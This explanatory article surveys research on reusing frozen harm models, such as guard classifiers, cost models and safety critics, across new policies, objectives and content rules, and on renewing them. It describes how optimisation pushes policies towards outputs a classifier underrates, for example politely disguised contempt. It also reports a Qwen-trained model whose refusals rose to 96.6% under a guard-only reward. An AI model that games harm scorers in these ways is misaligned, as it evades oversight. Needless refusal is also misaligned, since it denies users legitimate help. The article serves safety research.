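# Reusing one learned harm model across many policies and objectives

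## What a harm model is and how one comes to be reused

A harm model is a machine-learning model that takes something such as a forum comment, a chatbot's answer or a robot's planned movement and returns a number or label for how harmful it is. Chatbot companies use harm models to block dangerous answers, researchers use them to compare systems, and developers use them in training to steer new systems away from bad behaviour. Building a good one takes a lot of labelled data, so developers often train it once and reuse it *frozen*, meaning without further updates, with new systems and goals. Whether its scores stay accurate depends on the kind of harm model, what the scores are used for and what has changed since it was trained.

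### Policies, objectives and reinforcement learning

A harm model scores the behaviour of a system called a *policy*. Formally, a policy is a set of probabilities. For a language model, these are the probabilities π(y | x) of each response y to each prompt x, and for a robot, they are the probabilities of each action in each state. Here, *content rules* means the written definition of what counts as harmful in a given deployment, since "policy" can also mean a rulebook.

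The *objective* is what training is meant to increase, such as helpfulness or the share of coding tasks solved. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and training makes the policy more likely to produce highly graded outputs. For language models, the scorer is commonly a *reward model*, a model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses.

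### Four kinds of harm model

A *safety classifier* estimates the probability that a text or image breaks a set of content rules. For example, a company that runs a discussion forum might train one on many comments that its moderators have marked as abusive or acceptable. The classifier then gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a well-known real comment scorer. Classifiers built for chatbots, also called *guard models*, usually take the user's prompt together with the response. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model trained on more than 1.19 million examples, labeled partly by people and partly by a vote among other Qwen models. The model sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, where controversial covers cases on which content rules differ.

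Such a probability depends on the data used to produce it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Perspective's scores are based on an assumed even split between toxic and non-toxic comments. Suppose the forum classifier's scores are based on the same assumption and are otherwise perfect, so that in an evenly split sample exactly 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 are abusive. On a site where only 5% of comments are abusive, about 17% of the comments scoring 0.8 would be abusive.

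A *cost model* takes a prompt and a finished response and gives the response a harm score, which can be any positive or negative number and serves as a penalty or a limit in training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fitted theirs to two kinds of label. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses to the same prompt, and they also marked each response as harmful or harmless. If C is the cost, the model's probability that people find response y₁ to prompt x more harmful than y₂ is σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Adding 10 to every cost would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine where zero falls on the scale. The harmful-or-harmless labels set the zero point, so that a cost above zero means harmful and a cost below zero means harmless.

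A *cost critic* predicts the harm that will follow an action if a given policy carries on from there. In robotics the usual name is safety critic. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one for simulated robots. The robot's state and a proposed action go in; an estimated probability of future failure comes out, with distant failures counting for less. The only label is a yes-or-no signal for failure, such as a fall or a dropped cube. The rest comes from a recursion:

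Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 in a failed state and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the policy picks there. The estimated risk therefore depends on the policy. For example, a step towards a ledge is fairly safe if a careful walker takes over afterwards but dangerous if a clumsy one does. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from the random early stage of training can make a critic overestimate the risk, because accidents then follow even cautious actions.

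Finally, a *harm head* is the safety output of a reward model that scores several qualities at once. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with 19 outputs. One of them, "is-safe", was trained on about 30,000 examples with true-or-false safety labels, while the others covered qualities such as correctness and verbosity. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used graded labels for its model of image-and-text conversations. GPT-4o rated each response five times for harmlessness on a scale from −2 to 2, and the majority rating became the label. In both designs, one large shared network processes the prompt and response, and separate heads compute scores from its output. Wang and colleagues kept that network frozen and fitted only a linear layer on top, so their harm head can use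 only features the network had already learned for other purposes.

### Five uses of the score

*Measuring* a system means running the harm model over a sample of its outputs and reporting the average score or the share above some threshold. When the forum company launches a chatbot, it might score ten thousand of the chatbot's answers with the classifier it already owns and publish the result. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models in roughly this way.

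*Filtering* applies the same threshold to live traffic. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), most commercial chatbot deployments now use one guard model to read the user's request and another to read the answer. Some guard models score the answer as it appears and cut it off midway, which is harder because a legitimate chemistry lesson can begin much like a dangerous one. Every threshold trades misses against false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends accepting more false alarms in clinical tools and more misses in consumer chat. Filtering does not change the policy's probabilities.

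In *choosing among samples*, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the system delivers the one with the best score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank the candidates by reward minus weighted cost. They keep the language model, the reward model and the cost model frozen.

*Penalising in training* moves the score into the objective. With R for reward, C for cost and a fixed weight w, training looks for the policy that does best on

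maximise E[R(x, y) − w · C(x, y)]

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Developers often take the harm score from a tool that already had another job. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) turns the category scores of a moderation API into a safety reward, and *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does the same with the probabilities from Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model. Subtraction is not the only way to combine the two scores. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so that a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. GPT-5's training used this method.

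When the Qwen Team trained a small model on their guard model's verdict alone, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of mostly harmful requests. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalized refusals, the rate was 5.3%, and WildGuard, a separate guard model, still rated 98.1% of the answers safe. The team used outside judges to avoid measuring safety with the same guard they had trained against.

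*Constraining training* replaces the fixed weight with a limit d:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Training usually enforces the limit with a multiplier on the cost, which rises while the average cost is above d and falls once it is below. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces this multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the mean cost of a batch exceeds the limit. Both methods limit only the average, so under a limit of zero, a response with a cost of +9 is acceptable if nine others each have a cost of −1. Dai and colleagues started with a stricter requirement, that every response have a cost of zero or less, but gave it up as too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

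These uses require different things of the score. A filter needs it to be accurate only near the threshold. A penalty needs sensible magnitudes as well as a sensible order, because training trades the score off against reward, and it needs them wherever training may take the policy. A constraint also depends on where zero lies. Adding 1 to every score leaves the solution to the penalised problem unchanged but makes the constrained problem stricter. Good performance as a filter is therefore only partial evidence that a harm model is suitable for training.

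Suppose the forum company now trains a coding assistant, and the reward is the share of tests the code passes minus half the old classifier's score. (The numbers here are invented.) One answer passes every test, but its comments explain how to "kill the child process" and the classifier gives it 0.7, so its reward is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Another answer passes 80% of the tests, uses blander language and scores 0.05, so its reward is 0.8 − 0.025 = 0.775. Training will favour the second answer even though its code is worse.

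### What can change while the harm model stays frozen

The policy, the objective and the content rules can each change while the harm model stays frozen. So far, the forum company has changed its policy and its objective.

The *policy* changed when the classifier moved from people's comments to a chatbot's answers, and again with the coding assistant. Toxicity classifiers are known to do poorly on technical language. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) hand-labelled 6,533 code review comments, 3,213 of which Perspective had scored as probably toxic. Under their rules, which counted any swearing as toxic, about 20% of the comments were toxic, or some 1,300. Even if Perspective had caught all of those, at most about four in ten of its flags could have been right. Part of the reason is that developers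 use words such as "kill", "dump" and "junk" in technical senses. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* (2024) reports a false alarm on a developer's question about running applications, "will we have to start killing off the rest?" People wrote all of these comments, but an assistant trained on developers' writing would presumably pick up the same vocabulary.

The *objective* changed from pleasant conversation to working code. This changes which outputs the policy tends to produce, and it can change which harms matter. A coding assistant can do damage with a polite reply that contains a security hole, and a classifier trained on forum comments has not learned to detect security holes.

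The *content rules* can change while the policy and the objective stay the same. OpenAI's older rules on wrongdoing had its models refuse any request that came close to seeking advice or instructions. Yuan and colleagues describe the newer test, which is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. A classifier frozen under the old rules would still mark that overview as a violation. The Qwen guard's results give an idea of the size of the effect. They are reported as F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. When the guard's "controversial" label is counted as unsafe, the largest version scores 91.4 on prompts from one public dataset, Aegis, and 68.8 on prompts from another, from OpenAI. When the label is counted as safe, the same guard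 scores 76.0 and 81.3 on the same prompts.

A change in the content rules also calls for a different remedy than a change in the policy. New labels on the old examples may be enough when the content rules change, and some recent guards don't need even those because they take the rules as part of their input. When the policy changes, relabelling old forum comments will not help much, because they don't include the new kind of output.

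### Passive and optimised shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For harm models, the cause of the shift matters.

In a *passive shift*, the new policy produces text that differs from what the classifier learned from. The policy was trained without regard to the classifier, so it triggers the classifier's mistakes only by accident. Using the forum classifier on the chatbot's answers is an example. The error rate may be high, but the company can estimate it by having people check a random sample, and the estimate holds as long as the chatbot and its users stay roughly the same.

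An *optimised shift* comes from training a policy to score well. The coding assistant gets a higher reward for any change that lowers the classifier's score, whether or not the change makes its output less harmful. It may stop insulting users, as the company wanted. It may also replace "kill" with "terminate", which is harmless but pointless, or learn to express contempt politely enough that the classifier misses it. Training pushes the policy towards outputs whose harm the classifier underrates, so the classifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. Choosing the best-scoring of several samples causes a milder form of the same problem, because it favours responses whose harm the scorer underrated.

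Developers commonly keep watch on such movement with the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a trained policy π has moved from its starting point π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)], averaged over responses that π itself writes.

The KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀ is zero if the two are identical. If π₀ spreads its probability evenly over a set of responses and π spreads it evenly over half of them, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Many training objectives subtract a multiple of this quantity. Chittepu and colleagues say this is done to preserve language quality and to prevent *over-optimisation*, which means raising a learned score past the point where the true quality behind it starts to fall. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not in which direction. An assistant that learns to answer in French has moved a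 long way without exploiting any flaw in the harm model, while a small change can be enough to exploit one if it leads to harmful responses that the model misses. KL divergence also measures distance from the starting policy, not from the harm model's training data, so a coding assistant can stay close to its starting policy and still write responses very different from the forum comments the harm model was trained on.

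There are three broad views on reuse. The first is that a well-made harm model can serve many policies and objectives, because what makes an output harmful does not depend on which system produced it. The second is that a harm model needs *renewal* each time the policy changes, meaning retraining or correction with outputs from the new policy. The third is that a shared harm model is acceptable as a filter but should not be used in training. People who hold these views disagree on four points: whether anyone can judge harm without knowing the policy or objective behind an output; how much accuracy a harm model loses on outputs from a new source; how optimisation affects a fixed score; and what has happened when many systems relied on one moderation model.

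## The case for training one harm model and reusing it

Supporters of reuse first argue that examples of harm are hard to collect. Suppose one chatbot response in a thousand is harmful. A developer who labels responses at random would have to label about a million of them to find a thousand harmful ones, while helpful responses turn up in every batch. With robots, each example of harm requires an accident. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore want the accidents to happen where they do little damage, for instance in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by, so that the robot already has a harm model when it reaches places where a fall would do more damage.

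Harm also seems to vary less from task to task than usefulness does. An engineer may reward a walking robot for speed in one project and for carrying parcels in the next, but the robot shouldn't fall over in either. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which is dangerous whatever policy controls the car. The danger of a chatbot's answer often doesn't depend on its task either. For example, working instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous from a chemistry tutor as from a coding assistant.

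A harm model reused from an earlier task gives some protection as soon as training on a new task begins, whereas one trained from scratch is least accurate early on, when the policy is also most erratic. Training from scratch is also slow. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine when safety requirements change, which is to collect new human labels, retrain the reward model, and then run the reinforcement learning again.

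If this is right, a harm model trained on one task should prevent harm on another without retraining. The clearest tests are in robotics, because people agree on what counts as a fall.

### A safety critic on a new task

Srinivasan and colleagues used this idea in a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Training starts on an easier task where failure is tolerable. The policy explores widely, and the critic learns from the failures by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the recursion given earlier, which is a Bellman equation. For the walking robot and the robot hand in the experiments, the discount factor γ was 0.7, so an action that leads straight to a fall should score 0.7, and one that leads to a certain fall two steps later should score 0.7², or 0.49.

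The score then determines which actions the robot may take. Given a risk threshold ε, the robot follows a masked policy π̄ in place of π:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Actions whose estimated risk is above the threshold get probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. In the implementation, the policy proposes several actions, and the program discards those above the threshold (0.1 by default) and picks from the rest. If none remain, it takes the least risky action. The critic trains on recent runs of this masked policy, so early accidents don't inflate its risk estimates.

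With these settings, the critic gives little weight to harm more than a few steps away. A fall that is certain to happen in seven steps scores only 0.7⁷, about 0.08, so it isn't blocked. This is a weakness, but it may also help the critic transfer, because the next few steps depend mostly on the robot's body and the floor, and not much on the task.

The second phase trains the masked policy from the first phase on a new task. All its actions still pass through the mask, and its objective now includes a penalty for proposing risky ones. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during this training keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. Their proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the critic is exactly right and that the pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up in the new task. Reuse makes the second assumption especially hard to meet,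 and they leave the handling of unfamiliar inputs to future work.

The SQRL paper reports tests in three simulated settings, giving failures as rates and curves without totals. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate during learning was 1%. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while a robot with the same pre-training but no critic fell about three times as often. A five-fingered hand that had learned to rotate a cube a quarter turn then had to rotate it three-eighths of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, though the version without a critic was better at the task itself.

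It is not entirely clear whether the critic was reused without further training. The published algorithm for the second phase takes the critic as an input and updates only the policy and two multipliers, which suggests that the critic stayed frozen. But the paper also describes a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy, and an appendix compares the walking robot with and without continued training of the critic. Continued training gave a much higher reward on the faster walk, which the paper attributes to a less pessimistic critic. The hand was also overly cautious at times. The reused critic's errors therefore seem to have reduced performance more than safety.

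The main change between the phases was the objective. One variant also increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25%. The policy started as the one the critic had learned on and changed only through further training. The definition of failure stayed the same.

### Frozen against fine-tuned

Mani and colleagues directly compared frozen and updated harm models. For each state, their model predicts a probability distribution over the number of steps until the robot reaches an unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. After each episode, the program labels every state for training with the number of steps that passed before the robot reached an unsafe one. The policy receives the prediction as an extra input, alongside its sensor readings. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method, enforces the limit on harm.

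The harm model learns from many of the policies the agent goes through during training, so the paper argues that its output describes the state rather than one policy's habits. A version that learned only from the current policy's runs helped less. However, the model is not fully independent of the current policy, because for methods such as CPO the researchers discard data from older policies to keep the predictions relevant.

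The transfer test used two tasks from a simulator called Safety Gym. In PointButton1, a robot presses buttons in a set order, and wrong buttons, fixed hazards and moving objects all count as harm. In PointGoal1, it travels to a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. When a model trained on the button task was frozen and reused on the goal task, a new policy learned faster than under plain CPO and got within the harm limit sooner. But a model trained from scratch on the goal task led to better final performance, which the authors attribute to differences in where the harmful states lie. Transferring the model and continuing to train it worked best. This matched the final performance of the model trained from scratch and met the limit earlier. The updated model also beat the frozen one when the old policy was transferred too.

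The paper shows these results only as curves. For a sense of scale, adding a harm model trained from scratch raised CPO's average return on the goal task from 6.25 to 11.63. Having some harm model therefore helped a good deal, and having the ideal one seems to matter less. The frozen model did reasonably well given that the experiment changed the objective and, to some extent, the harms, since the goal task has no wrong buttons.

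*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) also found that a pretrained critic's early lead faded. The policy was a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It had to pick up household objects in MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark. It proposed 32 actions at a time, and a critic selected the one with the best predicted outcome. On new scenes and new objects, a critic pretrained on 64 tasks started well ahead of one trained from scratch. After one further round of training the two were level, and from then on the pretrained critic trailed. The paper suggests that the pretrained network may have lost some of its ability to learn, but does not test this.

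This is weak evidence against reusing harm models. The critic predicted task success, not safety, and supporters of reuse expect what counts as success to change from one task to the next. Both critics also kept learning, so the experiment compared two starting points and did not test a frozen critic.

However, the same study found that critics improved the robot's choices even with no training on the new objects, when those objects resembled ones from training. Success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks have less in common, training on as many as 64 tasks brought no improvement on new ones. If harm models behave in the same way, how widely one can be reused will depend heavily on the variety of harms in its original training data.

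### Fixed scores with adjustable weights

For language models, a common proposal is to keep the harm score and change only how much it counts. If a reward model has a helpfulness head h and a safety head s, its overall score for a response is

w₁ · h(x, y) + w₂ · s(x, y)

A developer could raise w₂ for a children's tutor and lower it for a tool that helps security researchers, without touching the heads.

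*ENCORE* (Li, 2026) does something like this with a model that has a separate head for each safety rule. Li noticed that the rules with the most widely scattered ratings tend to be the worst at identifying the response that people prefer, and so gives their heads less weight, which takes no further training. The preprint (*ENCORE*, 2025) also tries random weights, equal weights and one rule at a time on the same heads. Li's weighting beat random and equal weights on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark of ready-made response pairs. The benchmark scores the reward model's choices and involves no policy trained on the new weighting.

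An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some reason for caution about frozen heads. Their weights change with the query and not with the objective. A query that is purely about getting help might have a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and a neutral one 0.5 on each. They built the model in two ways. One was to train the heads, freeze them and then fit a small network that combines their outputs, which resembles what a developer would do with an existing reward model. The other was to train the heads and the combined score together. They then checked how often each version preferred the right response in a pair:

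| Score used | Labels differ by at least | Frozen heads | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness head | 2 points | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| Harmlessness head | 4 points | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Combined score | 2 points | 85.5% | 96.3% |
| Combined score | 4 points | 86.8% | 98.7% |

Much of the error in the combined score seems to come from how the heads are combined, though Wen and colleagues attribute it to errors in the heads themselves. On clear-cut pairs, the frozen harmlessness head was as accurate as the jointly trained one, but the combined score was still 12 points worse. A harm head can therefore be good enough to reuse even if the method for trading it off against helpfulness is not.

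Chittepu and colleagues have a way to recompute that trade-off. Their method, LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), keeps the reward r and cost c fixed, and the developer only chooses a limit τ on the average cost. For any weight λ on the cost, the ideal policy is a reweighted version of the starting policy π₀:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)

Here β controls how far the result may move from π₀. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which this cost meets the limit. The search used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Ten thousand repeats on resampled data, run to get a cautious estimate, took about two minutes.

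For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model picking the best of 20 responses, the weight was 0 for a limit of −3, about 0.6 for −4 and 17.4 for −4.5. The average cost, as scored by the cost model, stayed within all three limits. No weight was enough to meet a limit of −5. Selection can only choose among responses the policy writes, so reusing a cost model this way can't make a policy safer than its own best samples.

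Outside evaluations differed on how much the weight helped. When scored by a separate pair of reward and cost models, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the policy untrained, though a policy trained with Safe RLHF did better still. GPT-4o-mini gave about the same harmlessness ratings whether the weight was zero, calibrated or larger. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini doesn't clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the separate models. They may be right, but the separate cost model comes from the same research group as the data used for their own cost model, so the two could miss the same harms.

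The LARA experiment mainly varied the limit on harm, but it was also repeated with a different policy, a Qwen model. The calibrated weight for Qwen was 2.0, under a different limit. The paper does not state whether both policies used the same cost model. Even if they did, a developer who reuses a cost model should expect to recalibrate its weight for each policy.

### Content rules as an input

One frozen harm model can serve deployments with different definitions of harm if the content rules are part of its input. Jiang and colleagues' Configurable Safety Reward Model takes the conversation, the latest response and a written set of rules, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. Changing the weight on a harm score isn't enough when the rules change, because a new weight can't turn an acceptable response into a violation.

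They trained it on real conversations but changed the rules that applied to them. In some examples they added a category that turned an acceptable response into a violation. In others they wrote a strict and a lenient version of one category, so that the model could learn to score the same response as less safe under the strict version. Language models wrote these variants, which reduced the cost of human labelling. Some variants did not match the instructions given to the language models, so the researchers tested each pair and kept it only if they could be 95% confident that the strict wording caught more than 95% of what the lenient wording caught.

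The model had F1 scores of 94.6 on CoSApien and 75.8 on DynaBench, two tests with rule sets that were not in its training data. Llama Guard 3, a Meta guard model trained on a fixed list of categories, scored 84.0 and 13.1. The general-purpose Llama model that Jiang and colleagues started from scored 81.4 and 73.4, so most of the advantage over Llama Guard on DynaBench came from an ordinary ability to follow written instructions.

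The model does not follow the rules completely. Jiang and colleagues gave it responses that each broke one rule, and it marked 84.3% of them unsafe. Deleting the relevant rule lowered that share by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content lowered it by 70.8 points. The model evidently still applies what it learned about harm in training when no rule covers the content. A company that wants to permit something would therefore have to add a rule that explicitly allows it.

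Jiang and colleagues also used the model in training, where they think ordinary guard models fall short. A guard's probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, so they give little indication of whether a policy is improving. The researchers trained the same starting policy, Mistral 7B, under each of five sets of rules, for deployments that included an Arab publisher, a game developer and a public prosecutor. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. With online reinforcement learning, the configurable model gave the best combined result under all five sets.

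Policies trained with the configurable model scored higher on helpfulness (4.7 to 4.9, against 3.0 to 4.1) but lower on safety (0.77 to 0.85, against 0.87 to 0.94) than policies trained with the general-purpose Llama model as the scorer. A developer whose main concern is harm might reasonably prefer the Llama scorer. For the Arab publisher, the configurable model also gave a better trade-off than its competitors across the range of weights tested for the safety score.

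These experiments varied the rules and, for one deployment, the weight on safety, but every policy started from the same Mistral model. They also included no specific search for policies that had learned to exploit the score. The paper acknowledges that a reward of this kind leaves room for responses that follow the letter of the rules while still giving users what they wanted.

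## The case for renewing the harm model with each policy

Most experiments on reuse changed the objective or the content rules more than the policy. Supporters of renewal think such tests leave out the change that matters most. Developers fit a harm model to outputs sampled from a particular policy (or, for the forum classifier, written by people). Training then moves the policy away from that sample and, if the harm score is part of the objective, towards the harm model's mistakes.

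The remedy they propose is renewal, and Safe RLHF, from 2023, is an early and well-documented example.

### Three cost models in three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, the newest policy wrote three to six responses to every prompt, and crowdworkers labelled them. The researchers trained a reward model and a cost model on the labels, then trained the policy against both. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice called *red-teaming*, and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set.

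Crowdworkers labeled helpfulness and harm separately. They classed a response as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and animal abuse. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A thorough answer to a question about how to become a serial killer can rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. Asking about the two separately also produced more consistent labels. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

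The cost model's loss has one part for each kind of label. For a pair in which people found y₁ more harmful than y₂, it is

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is small when the cost model ranks the pair as people did. The other two are small when each cost has the right sign. For example, a harmful response with a cost of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, while a harmless response with the same cost adds about 2.13. The ranking part turned out to matter. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training made the policy much less harmless than it did with the full cost model.

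In policy training, the multiplier λ on the cost follows the rule

log λ_new = log λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ grows by about 4% in a step when α = 0.04, λ = 1 and the average cost is one point above the limit. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate ones improved the policy less than the multiplier did.

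By the crowdworkers' count, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% after the third round. The cost models' accuracy was as follows:

| Cost model's task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One model for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a response is harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Say which of two responses is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

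The figures come from three different cost models, each apparently tested on labels from its own round, so the 11-point drop after the first round does not by itself show that a harm model went stale. The later test data included prompts written to defeat the policy, and the responses came from a policy that had already stopped producing many kinds of plainly harmful response. Both changes probably made the task harder, and the figures don't separate their effects. Testing the first cost model on the third round's responses would measure staleness directly, but the paper does not report that accuracy.

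The last column, which bears more directly on reuse, shows a "unified" model that Dai and colleagues trained and tested on an even mix of data from all three rounds. If one model could serve all the policies as well as three separate ones, its accuracy should be close to their average of 88.7% on the first task and 74.9% on the second. It was about 3 points lower on the first and 4.5 lower on the second. The loss is real but not large, and some of it may come from how the researchers balanced the data.

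The fall to 2.45% also does not show that renewal was necessary. The later rounds brought new prompts, more training and a stricter limit as well as a new cost model, and no comparison policy went through those rounds with the first cost model.

### Why more of the old data may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes a more general argument. The paper is about reward models, but its argument applies to any learned scorer, including a harm model.

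Let π₁ be the policy whose outputs people labelled and πᵢ the policy after some training. Let L(θ; π) be the average error of a scorer with parameters θ on outputs from policy π. Given unlimited labels on outputs from π₁, fitting the scorer finds the parameters θ° that minimise L(θ; π₁). But the scorer's job is now to judge πᵢ, and the best parameters for that job are θ*, which minimise L(θ; πᵢ). It follows from the definition of θ* that

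L(θ°; πᵢ) ≥ L(θ*; πᵢ)

The two sides are typically equal only at the start of training, when πᵢ is still π₁. More labels on old outputs bring the fitted parameters closer to θ°, which is the wrong target.

The gap exists only if the scorer is *misspecified*, meaning that no choice of parameters reproduces people's judgements exactly. A scorer that could match them everywhere would be the best one for both policies. Suppose, for example, that the true harm of an answer is the square of its level of technical detail, t, and that the harm model can only fit straight lines. If the old policy's answers are spread evenly between t = 0 and t = 1, the line with the smallest squared error is t − 1/6. This line fits fairly well, and more answers from the old policy wouldn't change it. If training then moves the policy to answers between t = 1 and t = 2, the old line gives 1.83 at t = 2, where the true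 harm is 4. A line fitted to the new answers, 3t − 13/6, gives 3.83. The old line still ranks the answers correctly, so it might work as a filter with an adjusted threshold, but as a penalty it would be less than half as strong as it should be at t = 2.

In this example, the harm of an answer depends only on the answer. Changing the policy therefore changes the inputs to the harm model but not the relation between inputs and labels, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. A frozen harm model can become inaccurate under this shift even if the main premise of the case for reuse is true and harm is the same thing for every policy.

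The inequality does not show how large the gap is, though, and only experiments can settle that. A large network trained on varied outputs may come so close to human judgement that the gap is negligible, and a supporter of reuse could reasonably expect this of a modern guard model with a million training examples.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), retrains the scorer on the old pairs of responses but gives each pair a weight:

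w = [πᵢ(y₁ | x) · πᵢ(y₂ | x)] / [π₁(y₁ | x) · π₁(y₂ | x)]

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the first response and twice as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of six. On average, the weighted error over the old pairs equals the ordinary error over pairs from the new policy, so the fit now estimates θ*. In a toy task with a reward model too small to match the true reward, the policy's true score rose and then fell when the reward model stayed frozen. With weighted retraining, the policy came close to the best possible score in three stages.

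With language models, a few pairs can get enormous weights and dominate the fit, so the researchers capped the ratio at about 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. The remaining correction is very slight, since no pair's weight can exceed about 1.002, and a pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write keeps almost 99% of its weight. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also moved the starting point for the KL penalty to the latest policy, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it.

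For the main tests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The figures are the share of responses that this judge preferred to a reference response:

| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
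| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

For the Pythia summaries, the whole process took about 11 hours, against 9 with a frozen reward model.

A further experiment suggests that these gains came mainly from moving the starting point for the KL penalty rather than from renewing the reward model. In a single run on the summary task, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the starting point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2 to 3 points in the main experiment.

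OCRM also has limits that matter for harm models. It needs the probability the original policy gave each labelled response, and the forum company has no such number for comments that people wrote. The method's accuracy guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, so a policy that makes this weight ten times larger needs roughly a hundred times as many labels for the same guarantee. Weighting also can't supply information that the old data lack, so if none of the forum comments contains a security hole, weighting them can't teach the classifier about security holes.

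### Collecting new labels in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the more expensive remedy of labelling new outputs in each round. They too used a large reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from its labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the smaller model. Each of the four rounds added new labels on responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers repeated most set-ups eight times.

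In the first round, the policy's true score, as judged by the large model, fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. After four rounds, the score did not collapse like this under any method of handling the data, even when the small reward model learned only from the newest batch of labels. That model had no more data than the first round's, so its advantage came from having labels on more recent outputs, which is the clearest evidence here that renewal itself helps.

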